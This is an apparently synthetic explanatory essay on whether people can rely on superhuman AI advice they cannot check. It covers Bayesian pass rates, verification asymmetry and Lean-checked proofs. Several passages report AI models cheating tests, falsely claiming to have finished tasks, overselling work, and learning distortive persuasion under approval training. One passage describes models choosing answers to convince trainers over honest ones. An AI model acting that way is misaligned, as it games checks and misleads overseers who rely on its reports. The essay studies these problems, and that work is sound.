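# Does distrust of AI answers that humans cannot check extend to all superhuman AI advice?

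## Stating the argument and the objection

People already ask AI systems for advice on medicine, law, money and work, and with some effort they can usually find out whether the advice was good. But a superhuman AI, one that outperforms the best human experts in a field, would give some answers that no expert could confirm, and people would have to decide whether to act on them anyway. This problem falls partly under epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, where philosophers have long asked when a layperson may take an expert's word. It also matters for AI safety, because the developers of advanced systems may want those systems' advice on very consequential decisions, including how to build the next ones.

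Some argue that people should not rely on a superhuman AI's answers to philosophical questions if they cannot check them. Critics object that the same reasoning would rule out AI advice on nearly every other subject, and conclude that it must contain a mistake.

The answer depends largely on what counts as a check. Here, a check is a procedure that people can carry out without already trusting the adviser, and whose result depends on whether the answer is right. For example, if an AI claims to have found the factors of a large number, people can check them by multiplying them together. Asking the AI whether it is sure isn't a check, because people would have to trust its reply. It is harder to tell whether reading the AI's argument and finding it convincing is a check, because it counts only if a wrong argument would have failed to convince the same reader.

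### The argument in premises

Let Q be any question that people put to the AI.

1. The AI can argue persuasively for wrong answers to Q as well as for right ones.
2. People have no check on Q, so they cannot tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one.
3. People should not rely on an answer that they cannot tell from a persuasive error.
4. Therefore, people should not rely on the AI's answer to Q.

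The conclusion follows if the premises hold, so the dispute has to be about the premises. Premise 1 describes an ability, which is not very alarming by itself, since a good barrister can also argue either side of a case. The argument also depends on there being some real chance that the AI will argue for a wrong answer. Training an AI for approval is enough to create that chance, even if the AI doesn't lie.

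Suppose a developer wants a model to improve at philosophy and hires philosophers to grade its essays. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of essay that earned high grades. The grades reflect the philosophers' judgment, so they are a good guide to truth only where that judgment is accurate. An essay that happens to exploit a philosopher's blind spot earns the same grade as a sound one, and training reinforces both. This selection for approval, usually called optimisation pressure, removes the errors that graders notice and leaves the others. It can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this as a reason for caution about training AI in philosophy at all, since the training might mainly improve its ability to persuade people of incorrect positions.

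Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training a model to win over a receiver in a persuasion game that used cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. When rewarded only for persuading, the model found effective shortcuts, including strategies the paper classes as distortive or coercive. The training could also weaken the model's own ability to detect fabricated claims. This result matters more here, because a model with that weakness can pass on a falsehood without lying. Training the model on clean demonstrations first helped for a while, but it quickly returned to the bad strategies as the reward training continued, though it still behaved better than a model without the demonstrations at the same stage. Developers of ordinary assistants do not reward persuasion this directly,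 so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the pressure than for its size.

Premise 2 also has support, at least for ordinary people and present-day models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants thirty two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had each participant discuss five of them with a language model for up to five minutes per question. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, the wrong answer every time, or each half the time. The researchers used the fifth to measure how far participants still went along with the model. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the model that had always been right 67% of the time and the model that had always been wrong 21% of the time.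 Without that feedback, they followed them 38% and 48% of the time, and the researchers count the two models as equally persuasive. Arguing for the truth gave the model an advantage only when participants were already confident of their answer.

These questions had known answers, so the researchers had a way to check the advice. When they withheld it from some participants, trust stopped tracking accuracy. The setting was unfavourable to the participants, since the questions were hard (students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than chance) and the first experiment's instructions forbade looking anything up. An expert with a month and a library would do better. But no experiment with today's models can directly settle whether an expert would do better against a superhuman adviser on a question beyond the expert's own competence.

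Premise 3 is a claim about what people ought to do. Its best defence uses an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop treating some evidence as support for a conclusion without being a reason to think the conclusion false. Suppose a wall looks red, and then someone mentions that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer much evidence that it is. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, applies this idea to arguments. If AI becomes far more persuasive than any human, and difficulties in training leave it not reliably truthful, then the fact that an argument seems compelling is no longer good evidence for its conclusion.

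On this defence, the argument shows that the reader lacks grounds for relying on the AI's answer, not that the answer is wrong or even probably wrong. If people could learn that the answer was likely to be right by examining the system that produced it, or that system's record on similar questions, they would have a check and premise 2 would fail.

### Where the worry comes from

The worry owes a good deal to the computer engineer Wei Dai, known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency as well as for his writing on AI safety. Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, claimed that a good long-term future requires getting many philosophical questions right, and that these questions are hard for humans to answer. He listed five ways in which things could go well regardless:

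- People solve the important problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
- People solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and of what makes a way of doing it reliable, and program that in.
- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans to do it.
- Humanity agrees to stop technological progress after AI and before space colonisation, and spends thousands or millions of years thinking.
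- AIs stay obedient to their users, and enough users care about philosophy to get it right eventually, with no disaster in the meantime.

Dai claimed that competition, coordination failures and human unreliability make it hard to complete any of these without something going wrong. One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that when people have worked on a problem for some time and every approach they find looks difficult, this is evidence that the problem is difficult. He also granted a significant chance that humanity gets lucky and that solving philosophy well enough for a pretty good future turns out not to be so hard.

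This is a claim about how small the target is. The post does not say that people should distrust an AI's philosophical answers, and it does not contain the three premises above. Premises close to them come up in the comments, in Dai's exchange with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah was most optimistic about the obedient AIs. Dai replied that such AIs might corrupt their users' values, intentionally or unintentionally, and suggested as one remedy that people solve metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Shah asked why an obedient AI could not help with that too. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that arrives before people have made much progress on it probably won't be much help.

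Shah said that if Dai thought an obedient AI could not help with hard philosophical problems, this was a crux for Shah, and he wanted to see arguments for it. The proposal he was defending is circular, because to accept an AI's help in learning to recognise good philosophical arguments, people would have to recognise that the help was good. The topics of a later interview with Dai, published by the research organisation Forethought, include whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future. They also include the possibility that AIs' strategic competence, like their philosophical competence, lags behind their skill in mathematics and science.

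### Proving too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would establish something clearly false. In the classic case, from the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God is that than which nothing greater can be conceived, that such a being exists at least in the mind, and that existing in reality is greater than existing in the mind alone. He concluded that God must exist in reality, because otherwise one could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition. Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, applied the same reasoning to an island more excellent than any other. If that island existed only in the mind, an ordinary real island would be more excellent, so the argument implies that the island exists too, which nobody believes.

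Gaunilo did not need to say which of Anselm's steps was faulty, which is both the attraction and the weakness of arguing by parallel. Anselm replied that his reasoning applied to God alone. Later defenders tried to explain why, arguing that an island could always have one more beach, so "greatest conceivable island" may describe nothing, whereas knowledge or power might have a maximum. If that difference is relevant, the parallel fails. Arguing by parallel also depends on everybody agreeing that the parallel argument's conclusion is false.

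The objection to the argument about AI has the same form. The premises don't mention philosophy, so the conclusion follows for any question Q whose answer people cannot check, whether Q is about biology, foreign policy or the design of AI systems. The evidence for the premises isn't specific to philosophy either. Half of the thirty questions that Jones and colleagues used were about physics, and *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* concerns beliefs that people form through argument on any subject. But surely, the critic says, people should use a superhuman AI's advice on curing diseases. If the argument implies that they shouldn't, the critic concludes that it is mistaken and that there is no reason to believe it about philosophy.

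Narrow distrust is the view that people should not rely on AI answers in philosophy but may rely on AI advice in other fields. Wide distrust is the view that people should not rely on AI answers in any field to the extent that the answers go unchecked. The critic is right that the premises support wide distrust. But because wide distrust covers only unchecked answers, it is much less absurd than Gaunilo's island. The objection succeeds only if there is AI advice outside philosophy that people cannot check but should clearly rely on anyway. If people can check the advice on curing a disease, then premise 2 is false for that question and the argument does not rule out taking the advice. If they cannot check it, it is no longer so obvious that they should take it.

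A critic could add that the premises are not specific to AI either, since patients rely on surgeons whose reasoning they cannot assess. The parallel has some force, although premise 1 is probably a matter of degree. In the one experiment where Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers, participants went along with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. Patients also usually have some evidence about surgeons in general, such as how many people recover after surgery.

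### Three ways to reply

One response to the objection is to give up the argument. The essayist Bentham's Bulldog makes points in *Can AI do philosophy?* that support doing so. People know many things they cannot directly verify, such as that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, or that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago looking old. Humans also acquired some philosophical knowledge even though evolution did not select them for it, so an AI deliberately trained for it might acquire more. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that an AI able to get the important moral questions right is possible in principle at perhaps 60%.

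All of this is compatible with the three premises, because it concerns whether an AI could know the answers, while the argument concerns whether people could tell that it did. The same essay does conflict with premise 2 when it claims that people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so human philosophers could grade AIs somewhat above their own level, and those AIs could grade the next ones. But the argument casts doubt on whether people could still recognise better philosophy when judging systems trained to earn high grades. Forethought's interview with Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, covers whether people could tell at all if an AI were superhuman at philosophy.

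Another reply is to find a relevant difference between the cases, as Anselm's defenders did, and keep the distrust narrow. The natural candidate is that answers can be checked in other fields but not in philosophy. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, would dispute this contrast. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes him as regarding philosophy as a science much less distinct from the others than people suppose. Also, if checks are what matter, the distrust should cover every answer that can't be checked, and it would be a coincidence if those were exactly the answers in philosophy.

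The remaining reply is to accept the conclusion that distrust extends widely and deny that this conclusion is clearly false. This reply requires no change to the argument. How much people would lose by such distrust depends on how much valuable advice they could not check in time to use it, and on what would happen to them without that advice.

### Four pieces of advice

Four examples show how fields differ. In each, a superhuman AI gives an answer and a long, convincing argument for it.

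A pharmaceutical company asks an AI how to slow a degenerative disease, and the AI names a drug target, a molecule in the body for a drug to act on. The AI's reasoning draws on more of the biological literature than any team could read. If the target is wrong, a drug aimed at it will not work.

A group of rival governments asks an AI how to control a dangerous technology, and it drafts a treaty meant to last forty years. The treaty depends on predictions about governments that do not exist yet. If the predictions are wrong, the signatories may not find out until the thirtieth year.

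Suppose an AI developer asks its current model to examine the next one, and the current model reports that the next one is safe to release. Anything that went wrong in training the next model may also have gone wrong in training the current one.

Finally, a government making very long-term plans asks an AI how much weight to give the interests of people who do not exist yet. Two leading views in population ethics give very different answers. Totalism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. A critical-level theory counts an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. If one world has ten billion people at welfare 10 and another has a trillion people at welfare 1, the totals are 100 billion and one trillion, so totalism prefers the larger population. A critical-level theory with a threshold of 2 subtracts 2 from each person's welfare, so the smaller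 world scores 80 billion and the larger one scores minus one trillion, which is worse than having no people at all. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, estimates that a world ideal by critical-level standards might contain around 1% of the value that was possible according to totalism. The AI recommends one of these theories, and its argument is the best that anyone in the government has ever read, but they might well have thought the same of its argument if it had recommended the other theory.

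## Measuring what a check is worth

The government with the long-term plans learns almost nothing from finding the AI's argument convincing, whereas multiplying out the factors of a number settles the matter. Most checks fall somewhere in between, and people can place a piece of advice by asking three things about it:

- What checks could they carry out on it without trusting the adviser?
- Will the results arrive before they have to act?
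- How often would a wrong answer pass?

A check that wrong answers usually pass is barely better than no check, and it could be worse if it makes people more confident. So it matters how often wrong answers pass, as well as whether a check exists.

### Odds and pass rates

Suppose people give an AI's answer a 70% chance of being right before they check it. The odds that it is right (the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong) are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. They then run a check that 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers pass, and the answer passes. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the new odds:

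posterior odds = prior odds × (pass rate of right answers ÷ pass rate of wrong answers)

The ratio in brackets is 9.5, so the odds rise to about 22 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. If wrong answers pass 90% of the time instead, the ratio is barely above 1 and the probability only reaches 71%. Right answers pass equally often in both cases, so someone who had only tried the check on right answers would not know how good it was.

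The table shows the probability that an answer is right after it passes the check, for two starting probabilities, assuming that right answers pass 95% of the time.

| Wrong answers that pass | Starting from 70% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 80% |
| 50% | 82% | 45% |
| 90% | 71% | 31% |
| 95% | 70% | 30% |

The odds also give a rough idea of what people can use the advice for. If wrong advice would cost them some multiple of what right advice would gain them, then following it pays on average only when that multiple is smaller than the odds. At 22 to 1, they can afford to follow advice that would cost them twenty times what they stand to gain. At 2.5 to 1, which is what the weak check gives them, they can't. (This ignores risk aversion, and it is a poor guide to losses from which nobody recovers.)

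In practice nobody knows the pass rates this precisely, but people can estimate them by planting errors. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 defence of the strategy OpenAI was then following, describes deliberately making a model's responses better or worse and measuring how well people can tell the versions apart. The estimate holds for the kinds of error people plant, but an AI that has learned to satisfy the same reviewers may make other kinds.

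### Selection for passing

The share of wrong answers that pass a check depends on how they are chosen as well as on the check. Suppose a reviewer passes 10% of wrong answers, and an AI generates 20 wrong answers to a hard question and submits one that the reviewer will pass, if there is one. The chance that all 20 would fail is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, so a wrong answer gets through 88% of the time. Now suppose the AI's candidates are all right on 70% of questions and all wrong on the rest. An answer that passes is then right about 73% of the time, compared with 96% if the AI picked a candidate at random.

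This result depends on the candidates being wrong together. If each one had an independent 70% chance of being right, a random choice among those that passed would still be right 96% of the time. So this kind of selection causes harm mainly on questions where the system has no right answer, which are presumably the questions where people most need help. The reviewer could undo much of the harm by insisting on seeing all 20 candidates, since about 19 would pass if they were right and about 2 if they were wrong.

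Optimisation pressure in training has a similar effect and is harder to undo, because the person who reads the finished model's answer can't compare it with the rejected ones. In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a critic calls this pressure the main problem with the plan to have AI do alignment research, and another commenter replies that it is very unclear how big a problem it is. Both could be right, because the damage depends on how strong the selection is. With 5 candidates instead of 20, a wrong answer gets through 41% of the time, and passing the check still raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to about 85%. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* makes the similar point that people can over-optimise any measure, but some measures are useful to optimise for a while.

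Recent models already show some of this behaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports, from personal experience, that AIs oversell their work, play down problems and make sloppy outputs look good, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites developers' own evaluations of two models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Every candidate solution to an impossible task is wrong, so any that passes a check is an error, however good the check normally is.

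### Checking the answer and checking its source

People can also examine where an answer came from. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. An output check on a string theory textbook would be to read it and try to follow its claims. Someone who knows no string theory can do a process check by looking into the reputation of the professors who wrote the book and how their peers reviewed it.

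Most real judgments mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a police investigator listens to Bob's alibi for the night of a murder. The investigator believes it partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could have. An ordinary liar's alibi might hold together 10% of the time, and a superintelligent liar's nearly always, so the same story would be strong evidence from an ordinary Bob but very weak evidence from a superintelligent one.

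Carlsmith's other example is a manager who reviews an employee's code. The review might catch every innocent bug and still miss one the employee hid on purpose. The manager can still rely on the review if there are separate grounds for thinking that the employee isn't hiding anything. So process evidence enters the odds formula twice, through the prior odds and through how often people should expect a wrong answer from this source to pass. People often have good evidence that a human colleague is mostly trying to do good work, and Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get for AIs.

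The experiment by Jones and colleagues shows what a process check can add. Participants could tell the always-right model from the always-wrong one only if they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Those participants followed the always-right model about 3.2 times as often as the always-wrong one, and a ratio of 3.2 would raise a 70% chance that the advice is right to 88%. The improvement came from the models' track records, but people can build a track record only from questions whose answers they eventually learn, and they still have to decide whether it applies to a question whose answer they won't learn.

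Having the AI report what it knows may not solve this, because some of that knowledge may be what the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called "inaccessible information" in 2020. Suppose developers train a model to predict what a woman called Alice will say next. They can compare every prediction with what she does say. The model may predict well partly because it represents what Alice is thinking, but nobody can compare a report of her thoughts with the thoughts themselves. Christiano informally defined information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check would also provide it correctly. All other information is inaccessible. He was unsure whether even long-range forecasts are accessible, since that depends on whether a model trained on short-range forecasts would still be right over longer periods.

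*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by imagining a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Scientists there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts positions many days ahead. They can check any prediction by waiting until that night and observing the planets. But the training doesn't reward the model for explaining why the planets move as they do, so its accurate predictions don't show that its explanations would be accurate too.

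The developers could try to train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts as well. They might get a model that puts what it represents about Alice into words, or one that gives whichever answer it predicts the trainers will find most believable. On questions the trainers can check reliably, both models give the right answer, because a wrong one would lose marks. On other questions, the second model scores at least as well as the honest one, because it chooses its answers to score well. Any test the trainers can run therefore has about the same pass rate for both models, so passing it barely changes the odds that the model is honest. Christiano saw several possible ways of attacking this problem but no obvious solution.

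### Whether checking is easier than producing

A more hopeful view is that people don't have to match a superhuman AI to check it, because checking is generally easier than producing. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the examples of Sudoku and crosswords, which take a long time to solve and very little time to check. He also points out that a team of engineers takes years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while people can quickly find out whether the site works.

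Computer science has a formal version of this idea. NP is roughly the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, which would make checking a solution to those problems easier than finding one.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* claims that the principle holds much more widely, for smartphones, sports, employees and academic research. Its figures on research come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviewers can assess it in about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's acceptance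 rate, would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree and be wrong, because two with the same blind spot will agree about the papers that exploit it.

The same essay lists exceptions. Writing a signature is easier than judging whether one is genuine. Buyers can't test nutritional supplements without expensive laboratory equipment, and the market is often full of poor ones. The essay also leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run the code for fear that it hides something malicious. Rewriting the code from scratch might take less effort than finding the flaw.

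*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the principle that checking an answer is easier than producing one. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the result about NP only shows that checking is easier than producing for problems of that kind. Outside NP, checking can be harder. For example, anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

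Several commenters replied that a customer who wants a program that stops can refuse any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask for a proof. This seems right and applies quite widely. For example, someone can easily multiply two large primes, but anyone given only the product will find it very hard to recognise that it has exactly two prime factors. If the person who made the number also hands over the primes, the check is easy. Whether people can check a piece of advice therefore depends partly on what they insist on getting with it.

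It is less clear what people should insist on when the advice is that nothing is wrong. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on using AI help to oversee AI, notes that people can confirm a bug a model has flagged much more easily than they can find it themselves. But to rely on a program, people need to know that no serious bugs remain, and confirming one bug after another doesn't establish that. In the exchange below *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the critic says that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. The other side answers that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching errors.

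A meaningful chance of catching a wrong answer helps, though perhaps not enough. In the table, a reviewer who catches half of the wrong answers raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 70% to 82%. That may be plenty for a firm that can find and fix mistakes later, but it is not much for advice that people will act on once.

The defender also asked for examples of flaws that people can't recognise even when someone shows them where to look. The critic answered that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. The defender replied that software allows an independent test, because someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. The defender had looked at some results from a contest for C programs with concealed bad behaviour, and reported that laypeople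 can quickly recognise the tricks once somebody points them out. So the best evidence for easy checking comes from software, where people can settle disputes by running the program.

Even in software, checking a solution has become harder than producing one, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training coding agents. Any test is only a proxy for what the user wanted, and training widens the gap between the two.

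*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* guesses that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, and argues that this one disagreement leads to very different views of whether people can delegate work at all. But the argument about superhuman advice depends on how many wrong answers a check catches, more than on how much easier checking is than producing an answer. A check can take a hundredth of the effort that went into the answer and still let 90% of wrong answers through.

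### Checkability within and between subjects

Carlsmith sorts fields by how people evaluate work in them. In some, people have a clear number to improve, such as how accurately a language model predicts text from the internet. In what he calls normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted or whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data. Experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof still constrain the answers, and experts have come to agree on a great deal. In conceptual research, people can't rely mainly on experiments or formal methods, so they judge the work by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he finds the record of agreement and clear progress much weaker, though not worthless.

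Questions within a single subject can fall into different categories. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could evaluate it by its predictions and its mathematics. Some other debates in theoretical physics yield no testable predictions and are harder to resolve. Economists often can't run controlled experiments. Futurists can usually check their forecasts by waiting, but the result arrives after people needed to use the forecast.

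Bowkis and colleagues use two scales instead. One runs from crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria, to fuzzy tasks, where success is harder to specify and reasonable experts may disagree. The other measures how hard it is for humans to supervise the task. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. People easily recognise a picture of a bus, though nobody can say precisely what makes it one, and they can judge most writing well enough to train a model on their judgments. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, human judgment is systematically flawed, and adding judges doesn't fix that because they tend to make the same mistake.

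One of the paper's examples is the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it despite a lack of evidence, and physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. So even in one of the most successful sciences, a wrong answer passed expert judgment for decades, until physicists had a better way to check it. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

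People can sometimes check a fuzzy answer by its effects. A document on company culture is hard to grade, but the company's profits may eventually give some indication of its quality. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 post, discusses this case and adds that more direct checks tend to be riskier. Someone training an AI to make money could score it on a virtual trading account, a real one, or the value of a whole company. Each successive score is closer to what the trainer wants and puts more at stake if the AI does badly.

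A single piece of advice can combine claims that differ greatly in how well people can check them. Anyone can confirm the scores that totalism and a critical-level theory give to two populations, but no similar calculation shows which theory is true. An economist's advice on interest rates may depend on last year's inflation, a forecast for next year and a view about how to weigh savers against borrowers. People can look up the inflation figure today and test the forecast in a year, but they may still disagree about how to weigh the two groups long after that. Trusting or distrusting economics as a whole would mean treating all of these claims alike.

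## Judging scientific and mathematical advice

The critic's best cases should come from mathematics and experimental science, where checks are strong and refusing a superhuman AI's help would look foolish. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to about 17 million lines. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human understands all of them, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Before anyone checked it, the proof was also unlikely to be right, since people claim to have proved the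 hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpöge released the proof as computer code, and specialists certified it as correct within a day. The argument against relying on the AI would have applied in full if people's only check had been to read the proof and see whether it convinced them.

### What a proof assistant verifies

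The code is in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Each step of a proof must follow from earlier steps or established results by fixed rules of logic. A small core program, the kernel, applies these rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Its result does not depend on who wrote the proof, and an AI gains nothing here from being persuasive.

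A bug in the kernel could still let a wrong proof pass, and an AI that tries huge numbers of proofs might find such a bug. Specialists therefore ran the Riemann proof through several independent checking programs that work in different ways. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. For example, the twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. One way to write it formally is that for every number n, there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If somebody leaves out "greater than n", the primes 3 and 5 satisfy the statement for every n, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. That proof is valid, but it doesn't prove the twin prime conjecture. Other mistakes are harder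 to spot. When Lean subtracts natural numbers it stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0, and a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a mathematician would expect. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them.

People therefore have to read the statement, its definitions and the list of assumptions, but they can skip the proof. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib, the mathematics library built by Lean's users, already had a statement of it a few lines long. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement. The check covers only the theorem, not the descriptions of the argument in Alpöge's four-page note, and the article reports that he acknowledged some of these may need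 correction.

Letting an AI write the formal statement as well as the proof is riskier. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests language models on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, which earlier researchers had translated into Lean automatically. The paper estimates that the best current models would settle about 216 of them at $200 per conjecture. At that price, people could soon have more verified theorems than they have time to read. A mistranslated conjecture is often easier to prove than the real one, as the twin prime example shows, so mistranslations may be more common among the conjectures that models prove than in the original list. A mathematician who cares about a particular result can check for this by reading its formal statement, which takes far less time than reading a proof.

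### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely the work of a model it had not released. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that some unformalised results could contain errors, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had been more careful with an earlier, much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which it helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

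One day after the large release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated the main argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae cites a *Scientific American* report that experts detected the sign error.

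Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that percentage is a poor estimate of the error rate because it depends on how much people had read by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that lack Lean verification. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant and found just one with a formal verification, Infobae reports.

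Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, so people can rely on the formalised results once they have read the theorem statements. The argument for distrust still applies to the other results until a specialist checks them or OpenAI provides a formal proof. Waiting does little harm, because hardly anyone needs to act on a theorem in number theory right away.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. This would help readers judge the unformalised proofs. Suppose the model wrote a confident proof for every problem and OpenAI threw out those in which its reviewers found a mistake. If 300 of 4,000 proofs were correct and the reviewers missed 5% of the wrong ones, OpenAI would publish 300 correct proofs and 185 wrong ones. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real numbers. The true proportion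 of errors is probably much lower, because models sometimes report being stuck instead of writing a wrong proof, but readers who see only the successes cannot rule out a proportion this high.

### Proofs that convince and fail

Before the large releases, Feldman and Karbasi (2025), in *Gödel Test*, had studied what wrong AI proofs are like. To test whether a model could prove simple conjectures that nobody had yet proved, they wrote five problems in their own field, submodular maximisation. (A submodular function measures value where things can substitute for each other. For example, a laptop and a tablet together are worth less to most people than the two valued separately and added up.) They thought a strong student could solve each problem within a day. They gave GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, one or two related papers per problem and very little guidance, then examined its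 proofs in detail.

GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of the problems, with small gaps. For one of these problems, it derived a different bound from the one the researchers had conjectured. They checked and found that the model's bound was correct and their conjecture was false. In the first proof, the model used an inequality that holds only under a certain condition, without stating the condition or checking that it was met.

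The model failed on the other two problems, and Feldman and Karbasi write that its wrong proofs at first looked plausible and even convincing. They found deep flaws only when they checked the details, although they had written the problems and so were about as well placed as anyone to spot a bad proof. In these two cases, a quick reading by experts was therefore a weak check, and a slow one was much better. Two proofs are too few to estimate how often wrong proofs pass a quick reading, and any errors that the slow reading also missed would go uncounted.

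Slow reading also takes so much work that Feldman and Karbasi limited their test to one model and five problems. If each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts took two weeks to check, one specialist would need about 28 years to check them all.

GPT-5 is an old model, and its successors can prove far harder theorems, but they still make mistakes that are hard to see. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. No one noticed the sign error in October until after publication, although the company had good reason to look for it. The errors left in a stronger model's work will presumably be subtler, so people will need to read proofs more slowly or require more formal ones.

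### Results that nobody can survey

In the 1970s, philosophers were already arguing about proofs too long to read. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to work through.

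In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) claimed that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians count as a proof. A competent person can survey a traditional proof, meaning go through all of it. No one had surveyed the computer's part of this proof, so Tymoczko thought that mathematicians were accepting the theorem partly on the experimental evidence that a machine had run and given a certain result.

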